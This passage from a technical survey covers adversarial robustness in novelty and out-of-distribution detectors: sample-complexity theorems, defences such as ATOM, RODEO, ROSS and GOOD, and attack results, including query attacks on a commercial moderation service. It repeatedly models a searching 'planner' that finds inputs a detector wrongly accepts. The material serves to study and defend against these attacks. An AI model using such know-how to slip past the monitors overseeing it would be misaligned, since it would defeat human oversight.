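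Some classes, such as intervals, don't need a vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's analysis implies that a proper learner can succeed on intervals with only modestly more data, because some interval always agrees with the majority wherever more than two-thirds of the fitted intervals agree. They leave open whether voting among adversarially trained neural networks would improve generalization in practice.

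### What the learner must know

The learner needs a complete description of the changes the adversary can make, because it has to check every allowed change to every training example. If a spam filter's designers plan for misspelled words but not for text hidden in images, the theorem doesn't cover spammers who use images. Ashtiani and colleagues call this reliance on one perturbation type a major drawback, since a learner can't realistically know what that type is.

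Engineers might respond by allowing for a very large set of changes. This doesn't increase the number of examples in the bound, but it can raise R*, the robust error of the best rule in the class. If R* is 40%, the learner may end up with 40% too, however many examples it has.

### Why the earlier lower bounds still hold

The Gaussian result of Schmidt and colleagues is consistent with the new theorems because ordinary learning needs unusually few examples on its distribution. In the earlier example with a million features, ordinary learning needed one example and robust learning needed 15, but both numbers are tiny compared with the worst case. Linear rules on that many features have a VC dimension of about a million, so reaching a 1% error in the worst case takes on the order of 100 million examples, with or without an adversary.

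Image classification may well be similar. Large neural networks have VC dimensions far above the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so no worst-case bound explains why they classify ordinary images so well. The images must be easier than the worst case, and may be much easier for ordinary learning than for robust learning.

The switch example needs a different explanation. Gourdeau's lower bound grows exponentially with the number of bits the adversary can flip, while the 2026 upper bound doesn't depend on the adversary's budget. The bounds are compatible because Gourdeau uses exact-in-the-ball error, which compares the prediction on each altered input with that input's own correct answer.

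For the pumping station, a detector that labels every setting safe has a constant-in-the-ball error of one in a million, because nearly all random settings are safe and its label never changes. Its exact-in-the-ball error is 59%, the share of settings from which the controller can cause a failure. A detector that applies the true rule has an exact-in-the-ball error of zero, but its constant-in-the-ball error is 59%, because it correctly changes its label when the controller causes a failure. A learner can therefore satisfy the 2026 theorem with a detector that accepts every failure the controller causes.

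Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the true rule depends on whether some group of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Flipping any bit in the group changes the correct answer, so even the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100%.

The two definitions agree if no allowed change alters the right answer. If the true rule is also in the class, the 2026 bounds then limit exact-in-the-ball error too. Whether an allowed change can alter the right answer depends on the problem. Gourdeau observes that photographs of boats and dogs are far apart, but that it is easy to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8.

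### Tolerating a few failures

Another way to reduce the data needed is to require a weaker form of robustness. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an input as a failure only if the rule is wrong with probability greater than η after a random allowed change to that input. Setting η to zero gives worst-case robustness, except that the rule may still be wrong on a set of changes with zero probability.

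They prove that this can reduce the data needed to the ordinary level. For any small number η₀, they construct a class that needs on the order of log₂(1/η₀) examples when η is zero, but only a constant number when η is between η₀ and 1 − η₀. If η₀ is one in a million, the logarithm is about 20. The saving grows without limit as η₀ shrinks, but the proof covers only these specially built classes.

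For other classes, proper learners can still fail. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that for every η below 1, some class of VC dimension 1 has no successful proper learner. In their construction, every rule is wrong on exactly a share η of the changes near each example, so any additional error puts it over the limit.

A less abrupt limit avoids this. One option is to give each input a penalty that rises in proportion to the share of changes the rule gets wrong, up to a maximum at η. Another is to keep the limit at η but compare the learner only with rules that meet a stricter limit. In both cases, a proper learner can simply choose the rule that does best on the training data.

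A learner compared with the best rule against a worst-case adversary needs at most about d/(η²·ε²) examples, ignoring logarithms. With η = 1%, the factor 1/η² is 10,000. The 2026 results remove this factor for learners that vote, because a rule that withstands every allowed change also withstands 99% of them.

Probabilistic robustness offers little protection against a planner that searches. If 1% of the allowed changes to an input fool the detector, a planner will probably find one within 100 random tries, and sooner if it can use the detector's score to guide its search. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues trained a network that classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly. For 88.6% of the images, it was also correct on at least 99% of random changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. When an attacker searched for changes of the same size, the network's accuracy fell to 0.7%. A network with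 standard adversarial training was 47.1% accurate under the same attack.

### Applying the theorems to novelty detection

The theorems of 2026 assume labelled examples from a single distribution that includes every kind of input the guarantee is meant to cover. An engineer with only normal readings can still apply them, but then every example is labelled "accept", and robust error measures only how often the detector rejects a normal reading or an altered version of one. A detector that accepts everything has a robust error of zero, so the theorems place no limit on false acceptances.

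When the training data also includes labelled abnormal examples, the guarantee covers a planner that disguises a familiar kind of abnormal input, such as a spammer who rewords a known scam. It doesn't cover a planner that makes a normal input harmful, such as a cook who adds a trace of poison to a good burrito. If the change is within the budget, robust training teaches the detector to accept the harmful input.

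An unlimited budget for changing inputs doesn't help either, because a robust rule must then give every input the same verdict. A single example is enough to choose that verdict, so Montasser and colleagues use this case to show that a class of infinite VC dimension can be robustly learnable. For arbitrary inputs, Montasser instead points to learners that may decline to answer.

The theorems are more useful if the engineer has abnormal examples from all over the input space. Suppose half the pump's training examples are healthy readings between 41 and 63 degrees, and the other half are abnormal readings spread evenly below 39 and above 65. The sliver around 90 degrees adds less than one in a million to the ordinary error rate. But with a perturbation budget of one degree, an adversary can reach it from any reading between 89 and 91, which make up 1.35% of all examples.

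A detector with an average robust error below 1% therefore can't have that sliver. By the same reasoning, it can't wrongly accept any other setting from 1 to 38 degrees or from 66 to 99, so even an unlimited search of those ranges would find no errors.

This takes much more data as the number of features grows. With ten features, if an adversary can move each one by up to a tenth of its range in either direction, the inputs from which it can reach a particular flaw fill about one ten-millionth of the space. If abnormal examples again make up half the data, the robust error must be below about one in 20 million to rule out every such flaw. The worst-case bound then requires about 20 million labelled examples for each unit of VC dimension, ignoring the constant factor, and every additional feature multiplies that number by five.

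## What does robustness cost a novelty detector in particular?

The 2026 theorems don't limit false acceptances when all the training examples are normal, so a novelty detector needs some other information about where the normal region ends. One option is to assume the region's shape. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) assume in *ATOM* that it is a ball and work out how many normal examples a detector needs when an adversary can alter abnormal inputs. They also study how far outlier data can replace normal examples.

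### Detecting with a ball

In their model, each normal input has d features, each equal to the matching coordinate of an unknown centre μ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When d is large, the noise adds up to almost the same total every time, so nearly all normal inputs lie about σ√d from the centre. If σ = 1 and d = 65,536, the number of pixels in a 256-by-256 greyscale image, the typical distance is 256 and varies by only about 0.7 from one input to the next.

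The detector accepts an input if it lies within a distance r of a point u, and the learner chooses r and u. Abnormal inputs may follow any distribution, as long as almost all of them lie farther from μ than

τ = σ√d + σγ + ε√d.

The perturbation budget ε is the most an adversary can change any one feature. Changing every feature by ε moves an input a distance of ε√d. An abnormal input that starts beyond τ therefore stays beyond σ√d + σγ, where γ measures the remaining margin.

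If μ were known, the detector could centre its ball on μ and set r to σ√d + σγ. With γ = 4, r is 260. This detector would reject fewer than one normal input in 100 million, and no alteration within the budget would make it accept an input from beyond τ.

### Why it takes about d/γ² normal examples

The learner doesn't know μ, so it averages n normal examples. Each coordinate of the average is wrong by about σ/√n, and over d coordinates these errors combine to a distance of about σ√(d/n). The accepted ball shifts by that much, and on one side it reaches that much too far. The margin can absorb the shift if

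σ√(d/n) ≤ σγ, which gives n ≥ d/γ².

In the example, this is 4,096 normal examples, ignoring logarithms and constants, which can be large. Keeping the shift to a quarter of the margin takes 16 times as many examples. The radius is much easier to learn, because averaging 256 distances that each vary by 0.7 gives an error of about 0.04.

Chen and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, but not that they are necessary. For a ball-shaped detector, however, the number can't be much lower. If its centre is off by more than σγ, any ball that accepts most normal inputs also accepts something beyond the margin. In the worst case, no method locates the centre of a Gaussian much more accurately than the average of the examples does.

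The detector needs so many examples because the adversary can choose a direction, as with the two Gaussian classes of Schmidt and colleagues. If abnormal inputs instead came from random directions, at a distance of 260 from the centre, 16 normal examples would be enough to keep both error rates below 1%, even though the estimated centre would be off by 64. A random direction is almost perpendicular to the error in the centre, so the error adds nearly the same amount to every input's distance, and a slightly larger radius compensates. But a planner that knew the detector could search in the direction of the error, where the detector would accept inputs about 330 from the true centre.

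### Where the perturbation budget goes

Although the formula d/γ² does not contain ε, a larger budget ε increases τ, so the guarantee covers only abnormal inputs that start farther away.

If the abnormal inputs start at a fixed distance, the detector needs more data as the adversary gets stronger. Suppose they start at a distance of 264, which is 8 beyond the typical normal input. With no adversary, γ is 8 and the detector needs about 1,024 examples. An adversary that can change each feature by 1/64 can move an input by 4, which reduces γ to 4 and raises the number to about 4,096. If it can change each feature by 7/256, γ is 1 and the number is about 65,536. If it can change each feature by 1/32, there is no margin left, and more data won't help.

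The guarantee also covers more than small alterations. Since the abnormal inputs may follow any distribution outside the ball, they may all be at the single point the planner rates highest. A detector that meets the guarantee must therefore reject every input beyond τ, however long the planner searches. A few thousand examples can be enough for this in 65,536 dimensions only because the shape is given in advance and the learner has to find just a centre and a radius.

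### Replacing normal examples with outliers

Outliers close to the boundary also carry information about the centre. Chen and colleagues assume that these outliers lie on a sphere around μ, somewhat larger than the shell of normal inputs, and that no part of the sphere is too thinly covered. The learner then takes three steps:

1. Average the normal examples to get a rough centre.
2. Consider every candidate centre within a distance s of the rough one.
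3. Choose the candidate that has the fewest outliers within a set distance, counting any outlier that the adversary could move that close.

The true centre does well on this test because it is equally far from all the outliers, while a wrong candidate is closer to those on one side.

The normal examples now only have to bring the rough centre within s of the true one. Chen and colleagues set s to σγ², so the condition becomes σ√(d/n) ≤ σγ², or n ≥ d/γ⁴. In the example, this requires 256 normal examples instead of 4,096.

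### The price in outliers

Chen and colleagues argue that this trade is worthwhile because labelled normal data are hard to obtain and outliers are easy to obtain. But their general proposition requires on the order of exp(Cγ⁴) outliers, where C is an unspecified constant. If γ is 4, this is about 10^111 outliers when C is 1, and still about 130 billion when C is 0.1. To illustrate the reduction in normal examples, they let γ grow as d^(1/8), which lowers the number needed from about d^(3/4) to √d. But γ⁴ then grows as √d, so the number of outliers grows exponentially in √d.

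The number is so large because very few outliers can show that a candidate is wrong. With 256 normal examples, the rough centre is off by about 16. An outlier is closer to this rough centre than to the true one only if it lies at least 8 from the true centre in the direction of the error. A random point on a sphere slightly larger than the normal shell typically lies about 1 from the centre along any given direction, and fewer than one such point in a trillion reaches 8.

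Increasing s reduces the number of normal examples the proof needs, which is about dσ²/s², but the number of outliers grows exponentially with s²/σ². Halving the number of normal examples therefore roughly squares the number of outliers.

According to the appendix, far fewer outliers are needed when they are spread evenly over the sphere. The learner can then average the outliers themselves, and the error of this average shrinks in the same way as before, so about d/γ² outliers are enough. In the example, 4,096 outliers and 256 normal examples work as well as 4,096 normal examples. This doesn't reduce the total amount of data, so it helps only if outliers are easier to collect than normal examples.

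Real pools also contain many images that are far from the boundary, and some that are normal. The learner can discard most of these by keeping only outliers whose distance from the rough centre falls in a suitable range. If 1% of a pool is useful, about 410,000 images contain the 4,096 the learner needs. The proposition requires 41 million because it divides by the square of the useful share, but this seems to be slack in the proof.

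The exponential number is also only an upper bound for one learning rule. In this idealized model, 65,537 outliers in general position, even if unevenly spread, would determine the centre exactly, just as three points determine a circle. But this requires every outlier to be exactly the same distance from the centre, which real outliers never are.

The propositions that use outliers also limit how much the adversary can change an input. They require σ²γ² to be at least a constant times ε·σ_o·d, where σ_o√d is the radius of the sphere of outliers. If that constant is 1 and σ_o is close to 1, the adversary in the example can change each feature by at most about 1/4,096, which moves the input a total distance of at most about 1/16, compared with a margin of 4. The result for normal examples alone has no such limit.

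### Outliers on the wrong side

*RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) uses two small examples to show why the position of the training outliers matters. In the first, the outliers all come from one tight cluster. The best detector has a flat boundary halfway between the normal inputs and the cluster, so it accepts any abnormal inputs on the side away from the cluster. Half the test inputs are abnormal, so the worst-case error is 50%. In the second, the outliers surround the normal inputs evenly. The best detector accepts only inputs inside a ball, and the worst-case error is zero.

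The second example varies the distance between the training outliers and the normal inputs. Suppose normal inputs are centred on 0 and abnormal ones on 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an adversary can move an input by 0.5. A detector trained on outliers centred on 6 puts its boundary at 3 and has a false acceptance rate of 0.6%. If the training outliers are centred on 10, the boundary moves to 5 and the rate rises to 31%.

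Adding more outliers from the same source doesn't correct either problem. The error bound in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) includes a term for the mismatch between the training outliers and the abnormal inputs that arrive later, and this term doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

### Tests on photographs

Chen and colleagues tested their method, adversarial training with informative outlier mining (ATOM), on neural networks. The normal images came from CIFAR-10 or from CIFAR-100, a dataset of the same size with 100 kinds of object. The outliers came from a pool of 80 million small images collected from the web.

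Before each pass through the training data, they drew 400,000 images from the pool and ranked them from most normal to most abnormal by the current detector's scores. The pool contained images very similar to the normal ones, so they skipped the most normal-scoring eighth for CIFAR-10 and the most normal-scoring half for CIFAR-100. They then trained on the next 100,000 images in the ranking, altering half of each batch by up to 8/255 per pixel to make the detector's scores for them as normal as possible.

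They set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images, then measured false acceptances on six other datasets, including house numbers and textures. The table gives the average false acceptance rates with and without an attack that changes each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected outliers only | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 99.97% |
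| Adversarial training on random outliers | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| Both (ATOM) | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Selecting outliers roughly halved the false acceptance rate under attack when the training was also adversarial, but gave almost no protection otherwise. ATOM's rates rose to 26.9% and 45.1% when the attack used 100 steps instead of 40, with five random restarts. Mirzaei and colleagues later found ATOM much weaker under stronger attacks.

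The experiment doesn't test the theory's main prediction, that outliers let a detector learn from fewer normal examples, because every network trained on the full set of normal images. The CIFAR-10 results also raise doubts about whether selection helps by choosing outliers close to the boundary. If it did, the easiest outliers should have done worse than random ones. Instead, training on the easiest quarter of the 400,000 images gave a false acceptance rate of 21.9% under attack, almost as good as ATOM's usual setting and far better than random outliers. On CIFAR-100, however, the easiest quarter did much worse than the usual selection, with a rate of 62.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be noise.

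The choice of pool mattered at least as much as the selection within it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the 80 million web images with crops from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, ATOM's rates under attack fell to 7.5% on CIFAR-10 and 18.3% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 rate for an earlier method, which trained adversarially on random outliers, fell by more, from 74.5% to 17.1%. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) similarly finds that outlier data help most when they closely resemble the test outliers.

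Ordinary photographs work poorly as training outliers when the normal images are of a different kind. Mirzaei and colleagues measured how often a detector under attack ranked an abnormal image as stranger than a normal one. When they used ImageNet photographs as training outliers, the figure was 69% for CIFAR-10 but only 1% for head CT scans. When they made outliers by altering the normal scans, the figure for the scans rose to 69%.

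### Boundary outliers without an adversary

Ming, Fan and Li (2022) also argue in *POEM* that outliers near the boundary reduce the data a detector needs. In their model, normal inputs follow one Gaussian and outliers follow another, with centres on opposite sides of the origin. The detector subtracts the average outlier from the average normal example and uses the difference as the weights of a linear rule. Their theorem gives an upper limit on both error rates, and this limit falls as the selected outliers get closer to the boundary.

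The theorem includes no adversary and assumes that later abnormal inputs follow the same distribution as the outliers. It also doesn't compare selected outliers with random ones, which do better with this detector. With 10,000 features that each have a standard deviation of 1, centres 10 apart, and 100 examples of each kind, random outliers give an error rate of about 0.2%. Outliers right on the boundary give about 5%, because their average is only half as far from the normal centre but about as noisy. They are also hard to find, since only about one in three million outliers would be close enough to the boundary to meet the theorem's assumption.

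Selecting outliers did help in their experiments with neural networks, which also had no attacks. POEM keeps a probability distribution over where the boundary might be, draws one boundary from it for each pass, and trains on the outliers closest to that boundary. On CIFAR-100, this gave a false acceptance rate of 15.1%, compared with 19.3% for random outliers and 19.2% for three times as many random outliers. These results are better evidence for selecting outliers than the theorem is.

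### What a ball leaves out

Real normal data seldom form a ball. Chen and colleagues say their analysis extends to mixtures of Gaussians, which could describe a pump with two healthy states. But even a slightly less regular shape can require far more data. If the noise may be larger in some directions than in others, the normal region could be any ellipsoid. The engineer has to estimate its width in every direction, and a planner can choose the direction with the largest overestimate. With the usual estimate from n examples, the accepted region extends about σd/√n too far in that direction. Keeping this within the margin takes about d²/γ² examples, or 270 million in the example instead of 4,096.

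Artificial outliers can be oversimplified in the same way. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) criticizes methods that draw them from a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, outside the normal data. These outliers may not resemble real anomalies and may overlap with normal inputs if the learned features don't separate the two.

The model also assumes that almost no abnormal inputs lie inside the ball, but a planner could search for them there. Nearly all normal inputs in the example are about 256 from the centre, but the detector also accepts everything closer, including the centre. It accepts an input that matches the centre in 65,535 features and is 256 standard deviations away in the remaining one, because its total distance is typical. A burrito with average amounts of every ingredient but a huge dose of one poison could therefore pass. Checking each feature separately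 would catch that burrito, but it would not catch one with a lethal trace of botulinum.

*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector against an attacker that shifted each outlier toward its nearest neighbour in a reserve of normal data. As the shift increased from zero to 90% of the distance, the share of outliers the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. The paper also proves that no method that works without labels can avoid this loss when the outliers look like unusual normal inputs.

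## What happens when working detectors are attacked?

Researchers usually test whether a detector can withstand a search by attacking it. They train it on one set of photographs, such as CIFAR-10, take images of something else, and look for small changes that make the detector score those images as normal. Most of these attacks are white-box, meaning the attacker can read every weight in the network and calculate which change to each pixel would help most.

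The usual measure of a detector's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a random outlier a higher anomaly score than a random normal input. The AUROC is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for one that assigns scores at random. A figure far below 50% means that the detector usually gives outliers lower anomaly scores than normal inputs.

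Suppose a detector gives a normal photograph a score of 2 and an outlier a score of 5, and an attacker can shift either score by 2. Lowering the outlier's score to 3 leaves the ranking correct, but raising the normal photograph's score to 4 as well reverses it. If the attacker can do this to nearly every pair, the AUROC falls almost to zero. Reversing the detector's outputs wouldn't help, because it would then reject normal images that haven't been attacked.

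Altering normal inputs doesn't help a planner get a harmful input accepted, so attacks that alter only outliers match its situation most closely.

### Attacks on confidence

*Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019) attacked two detectors that treat a classifier's low confidence as a sign of novelty. Both assume that a network trained to recognize ten kinds of object will be unsure about anything else. One of them, ODIN, caught more than 78% of unaltered outliers from each source when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal CIFAR-10 images.

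The attack picked one of the ten classes at random, such as "cat", and altered an outlier so that the network would assign it to that class with high confidence. When each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range, ODIN accepted 69% to 82% of the altered photographs and handwritten digits. At 16/255, it accepted 97.4% to 99.8%. It accepted only 4.2% of altered images of random noise, but close to 100% of them with a different network.

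The second detector accepted at most 47.5% of the altered outliers, and the rate stayed well below 100% even with no limit on the changes. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the network's gradients, which guide the search, carried little information. If so, a different kind of search might have found many more false acceptances.

They also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. It put altered CIFAR-10 images in the attacker's chosen class 22.9% of the time, compared with 54.9% for altered photographs from another collection and 87.9% for altered noise. The training had searched for errors only near CIFAR-10 images, and the robustness it produced didn't extend much further.

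Hiding a detector's weights gives limited protection. Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service that returned only its confidence in each category. They started with 30 harmless images that the service rated as safe. For each of the four other categories, which included "explicit" and "drugs", they found altered versions of all 30 images that the service placed in that category, using about 3,000 queries on average.

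### Attacks on both kinds of image

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020), from the group that developed ATOM, extended the attacks to normal images. In its example, a car's detector might accept an altered mailbox as a traffic sign, or reject an altered stop sign, so the car fails to stop. Changes of only 1/255 per pixel raised one standard detector's false acceptance rate by about 95 percentage points.

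*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) tested a wide range of detectors against such attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, averaged over eight sets of outliers.

| Detector | No attack | Outliers altered | Normal images altered | Both altered |
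|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer with a distance score | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenGAN | 97.1% | 42.5% | 47.3% | 26.6% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 44.7% | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |

Chen and colleagues proposed the defence ALOE, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed ATD. ATD trains a second network to generate features that pass as normal, while training the detector to reject them. It also uses adversarial training on normal images and real outliers.

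A small two-dimensional experiment by Azizmalayeri and colleagues shows that these two kinds of training can conflict when normal points and outliers are close together. Training on altered normal points widened the accepted region around them, which reduces false rejections. Training on altered outliers narrowed that region on the side where the outliers lay.

Some earlier defences had looked better because their designers attacked the wrong target. OSAD's developers, for example, had attacked the classifier rather than the detector's score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues measured an AUROC of 81.3% for OSAD when they attacked the classifier and 54.4% when they attacked the score.

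Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, also attacked only the classifier, and rated only two of 16 detectors as even partly robust. Both use Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the training data, adjusted for the data's spread in each direction. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the same two methods directly on a vision transformer, altering both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, the AUROC fell to between 0% and 2.5%.

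### Why ATOM's score fell so far

ATOM's developers trained it to withstand altered outliers but not altered normal images, so part of its fall from 98.3% to 6.7% comes from an attack it wasn't designed to resist. Testing it on altered outliers is fairer, but the resulting 44.7% is still much worse than ATOM's own results suggested.

The two sets of results use different measures, but one gives a bound on the other. An AUROC of 44.7% means that the detector misorders 55.3% of pairs of one normal image and one outlier. If the threshold accepts 95% of normal images, pairs with a rejected normal image account for at most 5 points of this. In every other misordered pair, the outlier looks more normal than an accepted image, so the detector accepts the outlier too. ATOM therefore accepts at least 53% of the altered outliers. The ATOM paper had reported 20.6%, or 26.9% under its stronger attack.

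Both the stronger attack and the later one took 100 steps, so a longer search can't explain the difference. But the outliers differed. ATOM's original tests used house numbers and textures, among others, while the later test included handwritten digits, birds and flowers. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ATOM's AUROC for altered outliers was 72.8%, almost the same as ATD's 73.9%. A detector's resistance to one set of altered outliers is therefore weak evidence about its resistance to another.

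### RODEO

Mirzaei and colleagues compared their detector, RODEO, with several others under an attack of 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. The attack altered both normal images and outliers by up to 8/255. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and nine sets of outliers, the attack lowered the average AUROC from 95.1% to 1.6% for a vision transformer detector, from 97.8% to 5.1% for ATOM, and from 93.2% to 69.5% for RODEO.

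ATD scored 68.4% under the same attack, so RODEO's lead over the best earlier defence was small. The lead was larger with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, at 64.7% against 53.6%.

RODEO generates its training outliers from the normal images and their labels:

1. It looks up words close in meaning to the label, such as "nail" for "screw", and discards any that are too similar. It also adds descriptions of defects, such as "a photo of a broken screw".
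2. It blurs a normal image with random noise, then removes the noise with an image generator. At each step, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text steers the result towards one of the new descriptions.
3. It discards any generated image that still matches the original label too well.

It then trains a classifier on the normal images and the generated outliers, altering both adversarially during training. These alterations are essential, as the AUROC under attack was 0.0% on all six datasets where Mirzaei and colleagues trained on the generated outliers without altering them.

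As with the head CT scans, the generated outliers help most when ordinary photographs are a poor substitute for real anomalies. With a single class as normal, replacing ImageNet photographs with generated outliers raised the AUROC under attack from 42.8% to 94.6% on handwritten digits, but by less than a point on CIFAR-10. On photographs of manufactured parts with small defects, the AUROC under attack was just 14.9% with the generated outliers. RODEO also gets much of its information from outside the training set, since its image generator had learned from 67 million images.

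Even RODEO, which averages 69.5%, makes many errors that a planner could exploit. By the same calculation as for ATOM, a threshold that accepts 95% of the altered normal images also accepts at least 27% of the altered outliers. An attacker with 15 independently chosen outliers would have about a 99% chance of getting at least one accepted. RODEO's score also varies widely with the type of outlier. It scored 88.7% when the outliers were flowers, but only 37.8% when they came from CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble those in CIFAR-10.

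### Searching for plausible outliers

Planners are more likely to search through things they could plausibly make than to add faint noise to a fixed image. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested detectors against this kind of search in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. They trained an image generator on photographs of house numbers, so that each setting of its 64 inputs produced a new, realistic image. Their search adjusted those inputs a little at a time for 2,000 steps. It tended to keep changes that made the detector rate the image as more normal, but sometimes kept others to avoid getting stuck.

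This search used only the detector's scores, not its weights. Yoon and colleagues also tried searches limited to rotating, moving, resizing and skewing an image, along with a conventional attack that changed each pixel by up to 1% of its range. The table gives the AUROC for four detectors with CIFAR-10 as the normal data.

| Detector | Unaltered house numbers | Small pixel changes | Rotation, shift, scale and skew | Generated house numbers |
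|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAE | 93.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% | 0.5% |
| GOOD | 94.3% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| ATOM | 99.6% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 89.3% |

ATOM was almost unaffected by small pixel changes but did poorly on generated images, while CSI showed the opposite pattern. CSI's training had included transformations similar to rotation and skewing, which may explain its strong result on generated images. Resistance to one kind of search is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another.

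Yoon and colleagues also recorded how normal each detector rated its most deceptive outlier. For CSI, one unaltered image of a house number was rated more normal than about 1,800 of the 10,000 normal test images, so a threshold that rejects only 500 of those images would accept it. Every detector in the study, including several with an AUROC above 99%, would accept at least one outlier at such a threshold. A planner could find these outliers just by trying existing images.

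After 1,000 searches of the generator, the most deceptive image for CSI looked more normal than about 3,100 of the normal images. For ATOM, the number rose from about 3,800 to 8,500.

Images that fooled one detector often fooled others built on similar principles, but CSI and a confidence-based detector each caught the worst images found for the other. This suggests that requiring two different detectors to accept an image would stop an attacker who knows only one of them. A planner facing both would be a harder test, because it would search for images that fool both at once.

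The search is closer to what a planner does, but it looked only for inputs the detector would accept. The generated house numbers show that false acceptances are easy to find, but not how often a planner with a different goal would choose one.

### Smoothing and stable features

ROSS, a recent defence described by Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, works with detectors that are already trained. It adds random noise to each of many copies of an input and uses the median of their scores. It also measures how much the scores vary, because they tend to change more erratically around outliers.

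In ROSS, a high score means normal. Inputs above a minimum median score get a bonus, which is larger when their scores vary less. Suppose the minimum is 0.6 and two inputs both have a median of 0.8, but one's scores typically vary by 0.02 and the other's by 0.1. If the bonus is the excess of 0.2 multiplied by 0.01 and divided by the variation, their final scores are 0.90 and 0.82. The minimum matters because some outliers have stable but low scores and should not get a bonus.

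Stoica and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 40 percentage points over earlier methods under attack. Adding more noise makes their method more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Stoica and colleagues attribute part of the method's robustness to the fact that it doesn't rely on gradients, but Yoon and colleagues' search doesn't need gradients either.

Another defence, from Hossein Mirzaei and Mackenzie Mathis's 2024 paper *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, trains a network whose features move towards one of two resting points, one for normal inputs and one for outliers. A small change to an input displaces its features, but they then drift back. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, this method had an AUROC of 80.1% under attack, compared with 37.8% for RODEO. An attack would still succeed if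 it displaced the features so far that they drifted to the other resting point.

Changing the underlying classifier can also affect a detector, even without an attack. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently on ImageNet. The detectors got better at catching ordinary outliers as the classifier's accuracy rose to that of the standard version, then slightly worse as it rose further. Most of the less accurate networks had been trained adversarially, so making a classifier robust may make ordinary outliers harder to detect. An engineer who retrains the classifier should therefore measure the detector's error rates again.

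### Certified detection

A failed attack doesn't prove that no successful one exists, so certified detectors calculate a limit on what any attack could achieve with perturbations up to a given size. In 2020, Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein introduced a certified detector called GOOD, which keeps a classifier's confidence low throughout a small region around each training outlier.

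GOOD computes the range of values each unit in the network could take under attack. Suppose one unit computes 2a − 3b from two pixels, where a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, so its value is 0.4. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the unit's highest possible value is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. Repeating this calculation through every layer gives an upper bound on the network's confidence, and training lowers that bound for outliers. The bound is usually higher than any real attack could reach, because it combines the worst cases for different units even when no single image produces them all.

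For CIFAR-10, GOOD's budget is 1% of each pixel's range (about 2.5/255), less than a third of the budget in most of the attacks above. In Yoon and colleagues' tests, GOOD was also less accurate on unaltered house numbers than most of the other strong detectors. An attack within the budget reduced its AUROC to 71.4%, well below ATOM's 99.2%. However, ATOM's figure comes from only one attack, and another of the same size might lower it, while GOOD's certificate covers every attack of that size. GOOD has no guarantee outside the budget, and it did little better than guessing on generated house numbers.

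In 2022, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein reduced the cost in accuracy by certifying a separate, simpler network that estimates the probability p that an input is normal. An ordinary classifier supplies the probability c of each of the K classes, and the combined confidence in a class is

p · c + (1 − p)/K.

If the certificate shows that p can't exceed 0.2 near some outlier, then with ten classes the combined confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, whatever the ordinary classifier outputs. Engineers can therefore use an accurate classifier without certifying it.

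A third approach limits how quickly the detector's score can change. OCSDF, which Béthune and colleagues proposed in 2023, learns a score that changes by no more than the distance an input moves. If an outlier's score is more than r beyond the threshold, no change of length r can make the detector accept it. But a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 moves the image a distance of about 1.74, so the guarantee covers this change only for outliers that score at least that far beyond the threshold. In Mirzaei and colleagues' single-class tests on CIFAR-10, OCSDF scored 57.1% without an attack and 22.9% with one.

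Certificates let an engineer address part of the search problem by random sampling. Suppose the engineer draws 59 outliers at random from some source and certifies that the detector rejects every allowed alteration of each. The counting argument for clean trials then shows, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of outliers from that source are equally safe. A planner can still start from one of the remaining outliers or from a different source.

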